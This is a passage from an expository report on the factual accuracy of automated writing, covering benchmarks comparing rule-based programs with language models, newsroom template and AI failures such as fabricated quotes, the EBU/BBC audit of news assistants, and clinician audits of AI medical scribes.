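A bigger problem with the comparison is that GPT-4.1 wrote the programs and Llama 3.3 wrote the competing texts, so the programs may have done better because GPT-4.1 is the stronger model. The study didn't include texts written directly by GPT-4.1. Lango and Dušek did have Llama 3.3 write a set of programs, though, and a Llama 3.3 judge then checked all the output for unsupported statements. The percentages are the shares of texts in which the judge found at least one.

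| Test data | Llama 3.3 writes the text | Program by Llama 3.3 | Program by GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard WebNLG | 4.4% | 4.9% | 2.9% |
| True facts | 2.7% | 5.0% | 3.4% |
| Invented names | 1.8% | 6.5% | 3.6% |
| True facts with names swapped | 20.9% | 7.0% | 6.9% |

When Llama 3.3 writes both the rules and the competing text, the rules do worse on three of the four datasets. They do clearly better only on the dataset with swapped names, which contradicts what a model may remember from training. A language model may revert to the true fact, while a program copies its input. The theory predicts this advantage for a system that doesn't rely on memory.

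These percentages are rough, because Llama 3.3 graded its own writing and had also judged the programs' output during development. The swapped names seem to have caused errors in the judging too. A program that copies names should do equally well with right and wrong ones, yet the judge found twice as many faults in GPT-4.1's programs on the swapped facts as on the true ones.

The case for rules is much stronger for repairs. Warczyński and colleagues picked five of the faulty cases at random and gave them to a programmer, who took three minutes on average to fix each one without AI help. Lango and Dušek highlighted one word in each of 25 texts and asked two software engineers which line of code had produced it. The engineers took 9.6 seconds on average and were right every time. A prompted model has no line of code to which they could trace a word. The engineers also repaired every omission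 that the specialists had found, nearly always within five minutes. The repair times in these studies don't include finding the errors, which the specialists had already done.

Some of the programs' failures were easy to notice. None of the programs crashed on WebNLG, but some did on the other test sets, where the dates were in a format their author hadn't foreseen.

### Newer models on more varied data

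In WebNLG, a system has to state every fact it is given in a sentence or two. Most publishers want something harder, such as a forecast or a match report that picks out what matters. Song and colleagues tested language models on 100 inputs from each of five kinds of data, but they didn't test any rule-based system. Another model, GPT-5.1, marked the errors.

Song and colleagues took their data from a 2024 study by Kasner and Dušek. They report that 76 to 86% of the texts by small open models in that earlier study contained at least one error. The newer models did better. Averaged over the five kinds of data, GPT-5.1 found an error in 53% of the texts by Qwen3-32B, a larger open model, and 36% of those by GPT-4.1. Different evaluators checked the texts in the two studies, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

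| Data | GPT-4.1: incorrect | Not checkable | Misleading | Total | Qwen3-32B: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about a person, place or thing | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.45 |
| Ice hockey results | 0.01 | 0.36 | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.63 |
| Chart data | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.53 | 0.99 |
| Five-day weather data | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.76 | 2.53 |
| Phone specifications | 0.01 | 1.04 | 0.00 | 1.05 | 0.49 |

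The figures are errors per text. All five kinds of data had defined fields, yet GPT-4.1 made nearly nine times as many errors in texts about phones as in texts about simple facts. As with the box score, fixed fields alone don't make a task structured. A description of a person can list everything in the record, but a model writing a forecast has to choose from dozens of readings.

GPT-4.1 rarely contradicted the data. Of the 283 errors in its 500 texts, 200 were statements that the data neither supported nor ruled out, and more than half of those were about phones. Many of these statements may be true, since Song and colleagues suggest that models already contain a good deal of information about consumer devices. A correct detail added from memory is not an error by Thomson and Reiter's standard, but an editor would still have to check it.

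Incorrect facts were concentrated in the weather and chart texts, where the model has to summarise a long series of numbers. Song and colleagues print one forecast, written by a small model they had trained for the task, that gives a temperature of 7.46°C and overcast skies for 4 January. In the data, that is the reading for 6 p.m. on 3 January. The model apparently took the second reading in the list for the second day. A few lines of code that group readings by date would never make this mistake, but they wouldn't determine whether the overcast skies were worth mentioning.

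Low error counts can also be misleading, because a model can avoid errors by saying less. Song and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on short restaurant descriptions and then had it write 100 hockey reports. GPT-5.1 found no errors in the reports but scored their coverage of the important content at only 2.56 out of 5. The same model fine-tuned on WebNLG made two errors in 100 reports and scored 3.99 for coverage.

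All the models in these comparisons date from 2025 or earlier. The strongest current models probably make fewer errors, but the studies don't show how many fewer, or whether a model that no longer contradicts the data still adds claims that aren't in it.

### How reliable the markers are

Both people and models make mistakes when they mark errors in text. In *LLMs as Span Annotators*, Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) had crowdworkers and six language models mark errors in forecasts, phone descriptions and football reports. The crowdworkers had passed a qualifying test, but the researchers reviewed 108 of their marks and judged only 45% fully correct. In another 16%, the crowdworkers had found a real problem but put it in the wrong category, and 29% of the marks were wrong.

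The models did about as well, with 49.5% of their marks fully correct, although half of that sample came from a different task, spotting propaganda techniques. Some models flagged rounded numbers as misleading or reported wind speeds as missing when they were present. The sample of model marks also gave rare categories as much weight as common ones, so the share of correct marks may be higher across all the models' marks. Reviewing marks also doesn't reveal the errors that nobody marked.

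Models have largely taken over the job of marking texts because they cost less. Marking 1,000 texts cost about $500 with crowdworkers and $3.60 with o3-mini, one of the better models.

Markers are more dependable when they rank systems than when they count errors. Song and colleagues had three specialists mark 240 texts and measured their agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The specialists scored 0.90 on each system's average number of errors but −0.07 on misleading statements alone, which suggests they had no shared idea of what "misleading" meant. They might well disagree about whether the Leeds sentence in the Tarnbeck summary is misleading.

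Two model judges can rank systems almost identically but disagree about how good each one is. GPT-5.1 found errors in 34% of Qwen3-32B's phone descriptions, while Gemini 2.5 Pro found errors in 10%. Most of the gap came from statements that the data neither supported nor ruled out. GPT-4.1's high error count for phones consists almost entirely of such statements, so a different judge might have counted far fewer errors.

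If the task is narrow enough, a program with fixed rules can check a text against its data. Dušek and Kasner (2020), in *Evaluating Semantic Accuracy of Data-to-Text Generation with Natural Language Inference*, tested a script that searches restaurant descriptions for set phrases. It was right about 99.5% of the descriptions written by one computer system but only 88.5% of those written by people, because people word things in more ways than the script's author had foreseen. Whether fixed rules can check a text therefore depends on how predictable the wording is, as well as on the data.

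Dušek and Kasner's method uses a language model to check whether one text follows from another, and it can catch omissions. Suppose the data describe Blue Spice as a riverside pub, and the text says "You can bring your kids to Blue Spice in the riverside area." The method first checks whether each fact follows from the text, and detects that the text doesn't say Blue Spice is a pub. It then checks whether the text follows from the facts, and detects that the data don't mention children. The first check only makes sense if the text is supposed to include every fact in the data. For a forecast, someone would have to list the facts that matter before a program could look for them.

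### Benchmarks and systems in daily use

People usually wrote the templates that publishers have used for years, each for one kind of story, and have corrected them whenever a reader complained. The rules in these tests came from language models, had to cover 16 subject areas and had not been corrected in this way. They may well be worse than good hand-written templates, but none of the studies compared the two.

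The samples are also far too small to detect the error rates that publishers care about. To be 95% confident that fewer than one text in 1,000 is wrong, a tester would need to check about 3,000 texts and find no errors, but the specialists checked only 100. A rule that fails only when a company moves from loss to profit might never come up in a sample that small, yet it could cause an error in every such story during an earnings season.

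Tests that compare a text only with its data can't detect mistakes in the data. If a clerk types 48 instead of 84, a template that prints 48 is scored as correct. A publisher still has to correct the story, so its record of corrections includes some errors that these tests would miss.

The tests also score one version of a system at one moment. Once the system is in use, a data supplier may rename a field or change a date format, as happened between Lango and Dušek's test sets, and somebody has to update the rules. Updating 16 short programs is manageable, but Lango and Dušek say that updating the earlier system's 113,000 rules would be difficult, even though a programmer could fix any single rule in minutes.

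## Publishing records and audits of automated news

### The Associated Press earnings stories

By early 2015 the Associated Press (AP), a US news agency, was using templates to publish more than 3,000 stories about company earnings every quarter. AP's publishing record covers far more text than any of the controlled tests.

The figures come from Zacks Investment Research, whose analysts read press releases and regulatory filings and enter the numbers the AP has asked for. Zacks sends them to the software company Automated Insights, whose program Wordsmith turns them into a story. According to Nieman Reports, Wordsmith can put up to 500 words on the wire within a minute of the data's release. AP reporters used to aim for 130 words in 15 to 20 minutes.

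Editors on the business desk worked out Wordsmith's rules with developers at Automated Insights. A reporter can judge roughly when a company has missed its forecast badly, but Wordsmith needs exact ranges, which determine the wording and whether the headline mentions the miss. It picks verbs partly at random from an approved list, choosing "beats" more often than "tops". The rules also cover the kind of case in which the invented Tarnbeck template failed. When FedEx went from a profit to a loss, Wordsmith reported a loss of $895 million "after reporting a profit in the same period a year earlier" and gave no percentage.

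Wordsmith's story didn't explain why FedEx's revenue was down. An AP reporter did that in a separate article, citing lower fuel surcharges and a strong dollar. Philana Patterson, the assistant business editor who oversaw the project, told Nieman Reports that the agency couldn't get such details into structured form quickly enough. The AP also turned down some analytical sentences Wordsmith could have written, because it feared the extra complexity would cause mistakes. Staff always add their own reporting on 80 companies, and editors review the stories on another 220. The system is therefore accurate partly because the AP limited what it automated.

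Months of testing also contributed to it. White interviewed Patterson for the agency's own website in *Automated earnings stories multiply*. Patterson said that testers found "a fair number of errors" around the launch in July 2014, and that the AP and its suppliers then worked to stop them recurring. Editors read every draft before publication during the first live quarter. Most stories now go out without a human reading them first.

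ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, had a similar experience when it used a rival program to write profiles of 52,000 schools. Most of the first drafts contained errors, usually a figure in the wrong part of the text. Editors marked up the drafts, and developers changed the code so the mistakes wouldn't recur.

White reports that automation increased the AP's output of earnings stories tenfold, which implies that reporters had been writing about 300 a quarter. Later in 2015, Nieman Reports put the quarterly output with automation at 3,500 stories, and in 2017 Nieman Lab put it at over 3,700.

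Patterson told White that "pretty much the only time" an error now occurs is when someone enters a number incorrectly at the start, and that the AP makes far fewer errors than it did when reporters wrote the stories by hand. She told Nieman Reports that the agency had traced only two published errors to the algorithm since the project began. If the AP published 3,000 stories a quarter for a year, that is one error per 6,000 stories. But this count excludes errors that came from bad data and errors that nobody noticed.

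All of this comes from the AP, which had chosen the system and was promoting it. Patterson declined to give Nieman Reports exact error rates for the stories before or after automation, so outsiders can't work out how many errors "far fewer" means. No one outside the agency appears to have published an independent count, though a researcher could easily make one by comparing a sample of AP stories with the companies' published results.

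The rules also need upkeep. According to an AP report described by Nieman Lab, basic company information changes from quarter to quarter, so staff have to maintain the templates and data feeds, and journalists have to watch for errors after publication.

### Three template failures

In July 2015 Netflix published its quarterly results as it split each share into seven. The data that reached Wordsmith didn't reflect the split, and the AP's story falsely said that the share price had fallen 71% and that earnings per share had missed the forecast. According to Nieman Reports, Netflix's share price had more than doubled since the start of the year. A share that doubles in value and then splits into seven sells for two-sevenths of its old price, which is a fall of 71%. So Wordsmith's arithmetic was probably right, but it had compared the price of a new share with that of an old one.

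The AP corrected the story, but other publishers had already run it, and their uncorrected copies stayed online. Patterson thought it wrong to blame automation: "If the data's bad you get a bad story." On that view, the algorithm made no error in the Netflix story. But Wordsmith had no rule to hold back stories in which a large company's shares appeared to have lost most of their value, and such a rule would have stopped this one. Whether the data or the rules were at fault depends on whether the system should be expected to catch bad data.

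In June 2017, the Los Angeles Times program Quakebot reported a magnitude 6.8 earthquake off Santa Barbara that had happened in 1925. Quakebot fills a template with details from US Geological Survey (USGS) alerts. Researchers at the California Institute of Technology had been updating the old quake's location, and iMediaEthics reports that the USGS email system changed the year from 1925 to 2025 and sent out an alert.

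The newspaper told iMediaEthics that an editor reviews every Quakebot post before publication. The review didn't prevent this error, and an automated tweet went out as well. Quakebot relies on the USGS alone, so the post gave an editor nothing to check the alert against. But the alert dated the quake 29 June 2025, eight years in the future, which was a clue to the error. CBS News' *USGS Embarrassed By Fake Quake Report* also notes that the quake never appeared on the USGS website.

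People noticed the error quickly, because millions would have felt an earthquake of that size and nobody had. The USGS posted a correction about an hour after the alert, and the newspaper updated its story the same afternoon. A false report of a magnitude 3 quake, roughly the smallest that Quakebot covers, could have gone uncorrected for longer.

In August 2023 the newspaper chain Gannett published high-school sports reports that contained placeholders where the teams' mascot names should have been. The software apparently had no names to insert and no rule for handling missing ones. Readers mocked the reports on social media, and Gannett paused the experiment.

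| Failure | Cause | Silent? | How people noticed | A rule that would have stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netflix, 2015 | Data didn't reflect the share split | Yes | Not reported | Hold any story in which a share price falls by more than half |
| Quakebot, 2017 | Wrong year in the supplier's alert | Yes | Nobody had felt a quake | Reject dates in the future |
| Gannett, 2023 | Missing data and no rule for the gap | No | Readers saw the placeholders | Reject any text that contains a placeholder |

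A programmer could write each rule in the last column in a few minutes, but thinking of the rules is much easier afterwards. Patterson said of planning the AP's stories that "even then you might not think of every variable".

### Language-model errors in published news

In *AI in journalism*, Tobitt (2026) keeps a running list of AI mistakes and scandals for the trade magazine Press Gazette. Many of the entries from May to October 2026 concern who wrote an article rather than whether it was accurate. For example, *Science* magazine removed a piece by someone who had impersonated a real journalist, although it had found no specific errors.

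Some of the mistakes were as visible as Gannett's. The Telegraph published a paragraph offering "two additional subheads" in the middle of a story about Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, and removed it shortly afterwards. Bristol Live, a British local news site, left a chatbot's offer to write alternative headlines at the end of a Facebook post, where readers spotted it. The list can't be used to measure how often language models make mistakes, because it includes only the cases that somebody caught, and errors with no visible sign are the hardest to catch.

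A journalist at the Danish newspaper Berlingske used an AI tool to summarise what experts had said in an earlier Berlingske article, but the tool never received the article and made up quotes. Berlingske later removed a seven-paragraph section, corrected two other quotes and suspended the journalist. Gannett's system was also missing an input, but its template left an obvious gap, while the language model used at Berlingske filled the gap with text that looked finished.

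On 14 April 2026 the New York Times quoted Pierre Poilievre, leader of Canada's Conservative Party, calling politicians who had switched parties "turncoats". According to the newspaper's correction, quoted in CJR's *Erroneous AI* (2026), the remark was an AI-generated summary of his views that the AI had "rendered as a quotation". The summary may have described his views fairly, but presenting it as a quotation made it false. According to the fuller text of the correction in Willison (2026), the corrected article quotes a speech from April in which Poilievre didn't use the word about those politicians.

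Unpublished's *The New York Times Got Caught Using AI Hallucinations in Its Reporting* says that a reader questioned the remark on social media the day after publication. Pixel Envy's *The New York Times Published an A.I.-Fabricated Quote Attributed to Pierre Poilievre* says that the remark had also run in print by then, and that the newspaper corrected it on 1 May. The false quotation therefore stood for 17 days, including 16 after the reader questioned it.

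The third case is closest to the invented cause in the Tarnbeck summary. McClatchy, another US newspaper chain, has an AI tool that rewrites its reporters' stories for different audiences. The company tells its journalists that the tool "does not add, change, or invent facts". In April 2026 the Sacramento Bee used it on a story about sexual assault allegations against a politician, and one sentence mixed up the experiences of different accusers. The original story's reporters reviewed the new version and missed the mistake.

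Someone noticed after publication, and the Bee removed the line without publishing a correction, which CJR calls an apparent violation of McClatchy's own policy. A McClatchy executive said an editor had found it unclear which of four anonymous witnesses a statement came from. A count of errors based on the Bee's published corrections would miss this one, and the AP's count could have the same weakness.

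Simple rules could have caught two of these three errors. Software can search a speech for the exact words of a quotation, and it can block a summary of an article it hasn't received. But a rule that compared names and phrases with the original story could easily have passed the Bee's sentence, because the error was about who had experienced what. Catching it required knowing the accounts well enough to tell them apart, and even the reporters who had worked on them missed it.

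People outside a publication are often the ones who catch its errors. CJR's *Did I Really Say That?* (2026) is about a European journalist who apologised for using AI to fabricate quotes. A Dutch freelancer had noticed the suspicious article and contacted the magazine. People are good at spotting invented quotes attributed to them, but there is no obvious person to object to most errors in a summary.

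Limiting the length of the text doesn't prevent errors either. Arana (2026) reports in *The Daily Beast's AI Could Crack Jokes. It Couldn't Check Facts* that the US news site tried using AI to write 150-word summaries of news stories, and an error got through despite its guardrails.

### The EBU and BBC audit

In an audit, researchers choose the texts before they know which are wrong, which avoids the main weakness of a list of scandals. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, ran a large audit with the BBC. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, rated four AI assistants' answers to questions about the news.

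The broadcasters took 30 questions from audience searches, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" They put these to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in late May and early June 2025. Journalists then rated each answer as having no issues, some issues or significant issues on each of five criteria: accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of fact from opinion, and whether the assistant had added its own opinions. The EBU's total of more than 3,000 answers includes answers to extra questions that some broadcasters added, but the main percentages come from the 2,709 answers to the shared questions.

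The journalists found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers. They found significant problems with sourcing in 31%, accuracy in 20% and context in 14%. When minor issues are included, 81% of the answers had a problem.

The 45% includes answers with significant sourcing issues, so it isn't the share of answers that were false. An answer could be entirely correct but cite no source, or link to a page that didn't support the claim. Gemini accounted for a large part of the total.

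| Assistant | Any significant issue | Significant sourcing issue |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |
| All four | 45% | 31% |
| All except Gemini (calculated) | 34% | 18% |

Gemini gave no direct link to any source in 42% of its answers. In 54%, it made a claim about its sources that was wrong or impossible to check, compared with at most 4% for any other assistant. For example, when the Canadian broadcaster CBC asked about the Los Angeles fires, Gemini attributed its main points to CBC News but listed five sources, none of them from CBC.

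The test may have encouraged this. Each question began with an instruction such as "Use CBC News sources where possible", and the EBU suggests that Gemini may have responded by mentioning the broadcaster without actually using its articles. Few users are likely to phrase a question that way, so Gemini's sourcing might look better in everyday use. The accuracy figure depends less on Gemini, because all four assistants had significant accuracy problems in 18% to 22% of their answers.

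Some of those problems also appear in summaries. When the German broadcaster ZDF asked Copilot whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, the answer wrongly implied that the controversy had caused him to resign as an adviser to President Trump. It connected two real events with an invented causal link, as the Tarnbeck summary did when describing the Leeds plant. Of the 1,053 answers that contained a direct quotation, 12% had a significant problem with it. One changed a union leader's "savage pay cuts" to "drastic pay reductions" but kept the quotation marks.

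The error rate also varied widely by question. These figures leave out sourcing.

| Question | Answers with a significant issue |
|---|---|
| How many countries will the 2026 FIFA World Cup be played in? | 9% |
| Where is Elon Musk from? | 14% |
| Is Türkiye in the EU? | 18% |
| Is Viktor Orbán a dictator? | 40% |
| How many people died in the Myanmar earthquake? | 47% |
| Is Trump starting a trade war? | 48% |

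Each row is based on about 90 answers, so small differences between rows mean little. The assistants did best on plain facts and badly on questions that call for interpretation, as the contrast between structured and open-ended tasks would predict. But a question with one correct answer can still be hard if the answer changes. The Myanmar question asks for a single number, the death toll, and the assistants did about as badly on it as on the trade war. The toll had kept changing, and old articles with old figures were still online. Copilot made a similar mistake about the Pope, when it named Francis as the current pope and added that he had died on 21 April 2025.

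The assistants refused to answer only 17 of the 3,113 questions, or about 0.5%, and one of those refusals concerned a legitimate story about a Norwegian doctor accused of abuse. This roughly fits Kalai and colleagues' argument about grading, which is that developers train models to guess. Some journalists said that checking a single response could take several hours, and few users would spend that long.

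The BBC had run a smaller audit of the same assistants in December 2024, so its own results give some idea of the trend. The share with any significant issue fell from 51% of 362 answers to 37% of 237. That drop is too large to be due to chance alone, but the two rounds differed in ways that may have affected the results. The second had fewer questions about developing stories, which are difficult for assistants, and this may have improved their results. On the other hand, it used only free versions, while the first had used paid versions of some products. The share of answers with significant accuracy problems fell from 31% to 25%, which could be due to chance.

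The audit has its own conflict of interest, because the broadcasters whose staff rated the answers were also pressing AI companies and regulators over how assistants use their journalism. The journalists rated only AI answers, so the results don't show how many significant issues they would have found in ordinary news articles.

### From news questions to newsroom copy

The 45% describes AI assistants that answer news questions, so it shouldn't be read as an error rate for newsrooms that use AI. An assistant has to find its own sources, decide which are reliable and up to date, and combine them, while McClatchy's tool starts from a single article that reporters have already checked. The tool can't cite a satirical radio show as fact, as Gemini did in an answer for Radio France, unless the article already does. It also doesn't need to list sources, so the audit's largest category of problem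 hardly applies to it.

A newsroom can also check text before publication and correct it afterwards, while an assistant's answer goes straight to one person, and nobody else may ever see it. The review at the Sacramento Bee failed, but a newsroom that reviews its copy will probably catch some errors that would have reached an assistant's user. Checking a newsroom's own AI summaries against the source articles, as some Norwegian newsrooms have done, would more directly measure how accurate AI is in newsroom use.

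The audit's accuracy figure is also out of date. The BBC's tests used GPT-4o for ChatGPT and Gemini 2.5 Flash for Gemini, and OpenAI and Google have since released much stronger models. When the audit came out, the EBU (2025) was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis, but it doesn't appear to have published a 2026 round. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) reports that, at a United Nations event in July 2026, the EBU called for AI companies to be more accountable. The article still cites the 2025 figures.

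Other organisations have run newer tests, though none repeats the audit. Huo (2026), in *AI chatbots may be better than search engines*, describes a test by the US broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites. They turned false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia into questions for chatbots and search engines. The chatbots mostly debunked the falsehoods and were less likely than search engines to pass them on uncritically. The AI summaries above search results did worse. But a chatbot that recognises well-known propaganda may still get a death toll wrong when the figure is changing.

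The British fact-checking charity Full Fact tested for that kind of mistake in *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* by putting the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. Its staff marked the answers to 22 of the questions by hand. Many answers were accurate, and none repeated the core misinformation around the more sensitive topics. But the chatbots sometimes presented old information as current or missed policy changes. Several also described rules that apply in only one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere, so a reader in Scotland could get the law for England.

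## Clinician audits of AI-written medical notes and summaries

Auditors of ambient scribes usually have the source from the start, unlike the broadcasters' journalists, who had to find sources before they could check an assistant's answer. This is because a scribe writes its note from a single conversation, and a transcript contains nearly everything that was said.

### Comparing a note with its transcript

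Auditors look for hallucinations by checking whether the transcript supports each sentence of the note. To find omissions, they decide which sentences in the transcript matter clinically and check whether the note includes them.

Omissions in a note can be harder to find than false statements. Suppose a patient tells her doctor that she takes ibuprofen most days and that penicillin once gave her a rash. If the note lists an aspirin allergy, an auditor can search the transcript for "aspirin" and find the mistake in seconds. But if the note leaves out the ibuprofen, every sentence in it may still be true, so the auditor has to spot the remark in the transcript, decide that it belongs in the note, and read the whole note to make sure it isn't under another heading.

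Omissions also take more reading to find than hallucinations. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025), doctors checked 12,999 sentences of notes for hallucinations and 49,590 sentences of transcripts for omissions.

Language models have the same difficulty. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) summarises tests from a companion paper, *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026). On a scale where 0.5 is chance, models scored 0.79 to 0.94 at telling notes with added or altered content from clean ones, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when the fault was a missing fact. They did better when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. Even then, the more sensitive of two such methods caught only 37% of the notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 6% of the clean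 ones.

Auditors have no standard scale for harm, so a "major" error in one study has no exact equivalent in another. Asgari and colleagues call an error major if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment, and minor otherwise. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Williams, Bains and colleagues, 2025) checks each section of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 summaries of 100 emergency visits for errors and scores potential harm from 0 to 7. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) uses a scale from 0 to 5.

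Some large studies of scribes don't audit notes. Lukac and colleagues ran a randomised trial of two commercial scribes, in which doctors assigned to a scribe saw patients in 48,349 visits. According to Fox and colleagues, the trial measured the doctors' experience and used a survey to collect reports of errors. Doctors can report only the errors they noticed and remembered, so even a trial this large can't show how many notes were wrong.

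### Hallucinations and omissions in 450 notes

Asgari and colleagues ran 18 experiments with 25 consultations each. Most of the experiments tested a different prompt or workflow for GPT-4. In nearly all the consultations, doctors saw actors playing patients. Two doctors checked every sentence, and a senior clinician settled their disagreements.

| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences checked | 12,999 in notes | 49,590 in transcripts |
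| Errors | 191 (1.47%) | 1,712 (3.45%) |
| Errors rated major | 84 (44%) | 286 (17%) |
| Errors per note (calculated) | 0.4 | 3.8 |
| Major errors per note (calculated) | 0.2 | 0.6 |

The two headline percentages have different denominators, so they don't show how much more common omissions were. The average note had nine omissions for every hallucination. Asgari and colleagues emphasise that a hallucination was more likely than an omission to be major, but omissions still made up 77% of the major errors, and a doctor could not fix those just by deleting false statements.

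The notes averaged 29 sentences. If hallucinations occurred independently at a rate of 1.47% per sentence, 35% of notes would contain at least one. The share would be lower if hallucinations clustered in the same notes.

Fabrications made up 43% of the hallucinations. Another 30% were negations of something established in the conversation, and 17% mixed up unrelated topics. The remaining 10% stated a cause that the transcript didn't support, as the Tarnbeck summary did with the Leeds plant. Major hallucinations were most common in the plan (21%), followed by the assessment (10.5%) and the symptoms (5.2%). Colleagues and patients use the plan to decide what to do next, so a false statement there can lead directly to the wrong treatment. Of the major omissions, 55% concerned the patient's current problem, 35% concerned medical history, medication, family or social history, and only 10% concerned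 the plan and what the doctor had explained.

The 1.47% figure is an average over good and bad ways of using GPT-4. In one experiment, the model first broke the transcript into separate facts and then wrote the note from those. This produced 54 hallucinations in 25 notes, more than a quarter of the study's total, even though the list of facts was a tidier input than the transcript. An ordinary structured prompt had produced nine.

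The best results came from two later prompts. One led to one major hallucination and ten major omissions in 25 notes. The other, which made GPT-4 fill in a fixed set of fields, led to two major hallucinations and no major omissions. Asgari and colleagues conclude that careful prompting can push error rates below those of human note-takers. For the human rates, they rely on an earlier study that found an average of one error and four omissions per note.

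The study's own comparison was less clear. Notes that clinicians wrote from the transcripts had slightly more hallucinations than the AI notes but fewer omissions. Many prompts were each tried on only 25 consultations, so the results of the best two were probably helped a little by luck and might be worse for new patients.

All the authors worked for Tortus AI, which makes a scribe, and the first prompts they tested came from the company's product. The study used a 2023 version of GPT-4, so its rates are weak evidence about current scribes. The gap between omissions and hallucinations may still hold, since newer studies have found it too.

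### An audit of three commercial scribes

Fox and colleagues tested products on the market in the summer of 2026. They ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes, which they don't name, and collected 565 notes. Of the consultations, 57 came from the set of British mock consultations that Asgari and colleagues had also used, 45 were simulated American consultations, and the researchers wrote the other 40.

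Language models did most of the checking. Claude Opus 5 went through every note 12 times, looking for a particular type of failure in each of the first 11 passes and for any other failures in the last. It proposed 13,678 possible errors and rated 5,898 of them important enough to keep. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 then each read the note and the transcript, with instructions to reject a suspected error if they could reasonably defend the note. When they disagreed, GPT-5.4 decided.

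This left 618 findings. Several findings often describe the same mistake, so Fox and colleagues estimate that there were about 265 distinct errors. At least one error appeared in 177 of the 565 notes (31.3%, 95% confidence interval 27.0% to 35.6%).

Many of the errors look normal in a finished note. Two of the scribes recorded physical examinations in their notes of telephone consultations. One scribe listed nifedipine, a blood-pressure drug, for a patient who takes ibuprofen for menstrual cramps. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer about allergies was inaudible, and a scribe filled the gap with an allergy to aspirin, which could lead a doctor to withhold aspirin from someone having a heart attack. The language model at Berlingske had filled a gap in the same way.

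In one consultation, the doctor proposed a thumb spica, a splint that holds the thumb still, then immediately changed to a wrist brace. Two scribes wrongly recorded that the spica was used, one of them writing "Thumb spica applied". Simple text matching would miss this error because the doctor did say "thumb spica". All the examples come from one consultation, so they show that the failure can happen but not how often.

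The 31.3% depends partly on the test conditions. None of the scribes had a patient record, and they often invented a name or sex nobody had stated, or turned "yesterday" into a calendar date. A scribe connected to a hospital's records might avoid many of these errors. Excluding both kinds of error, the share of faulty notes falls to 24.8%. The mix of consultations also matters, because the share was 43% for the British mock consultations but 18% or less for the ones the researchers wrote.

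The reviewers' strictness matters far more. Fox and colleagues compared the verdicts on 1,295 of the suspected errors, from 115 notes, under different instructions.

| Reviewer | Suspected errors upheld | Notes with at least one error |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, told to reject if defensible | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5, told to reject if defensible | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both, with GPT-5.4 settling disagreements | 10.3% | 27.8% |
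| Claude Opus 5, told to keep anything worth correcting | 79.0% | 96.5% |

The last row uses the standard of someone informally reading a note before signing it, and almost every note needs a correction by that standard. So if the errors in the strict figure are real, that figure is closer to a minimum than a best estimate.

Two clinicians checked the panel's findings. A physician co-author upheld 20 of 21, and an independent clinician upheld all 12 in a separate sample. But the samples also included 13 suspected errors that the panel had rejected, and the clinicians judged all of those genuine too. Either the panel was much stricter than a practising doctor, or clinicians tend to agree when shown a possible error. The test can't distinguish between these explanations because the clinicians accepted 45 of the 46 items they saw.

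Fox and colleagues build commercial evaluation tools, so they benefit if hospitals worry about how to measure scribes. They have released their prompts and findings but not the scribes' notes, so outsiders can rerun the method but can't fully recheck these results.

How strict an audit is also affects which errors seem most common. Omissions made up 54% to 86% of errors in three earlier audits that Fox and colleagues reviewed, but only 23% of their own 618 findings. Their panel upheld 25% of suspected fabrications and 6% of suspected omissions. A model can determine whether the transcript contains a fact, but it can nearly always produce a reason for leaving one out. The panel also counted a fact as present if it appeared anywhere in the note, while some auditors count it as missing if it isn't in the right section.

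Studies disagree less when they count in the same unit. In Taylor and colleagues' study, physicians assessed 356 of the 7,545 notes that an AI scribe had drafted for them and found accidental omissions in 18% of those assessed. Fox and colleagues found omissions in 15.4% of notes. The agreement is only mildly reassuring, since busy physicians judging their own notes could easily have missed some omissions.

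### When an inference counts as a hallucination

Auditors also disagree about how much a scribe may infer. Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Literal Summarization*, had a language model judge AI-written notes of 100 consultations under two rules. The literal rule counted any claim not explicitly stated in the transcript as a hallucination, and the average hallucination rate was 35.2%. The second rule allowed synonyms, standard clinical phrases and reasonable medical inferences, and the judge could consult medical reference material. The rate fell to 9.1%, close to the 10.4% that human annotators found.

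One of their examples is a man with burning stomach pain who takes ibuprofen nearly every day. The table shows how each rule treats possible claims about him.

| Claim in the note | What the conversation contains | Literal rule | Inference allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| He takes lisinopril | He says "Zestril", a brand name for lisinopril | Hallucination | Supported |
| Nausea without emesis | He has nausea but no vomiting | Hallucination | Supported |
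| Peptic ulcer disease caused by painkillers | Symptoms, ibuprofen and a father with ulcers, but no stated diagnosis | Hallucination | Supported |
| Consider a specialist referral if symptoms persist | Nobody mentions a referral | Hallucination | Supported |
| Allergic to sulfonamides | He mentions only penicillin | Hallucination | Hallucination |

The literal rule is wrong about the first two rows, since Zestril is a brand name for lisinopril and emesis means vomiting. An audit that counts these as hallucinations exaggerates the danger.

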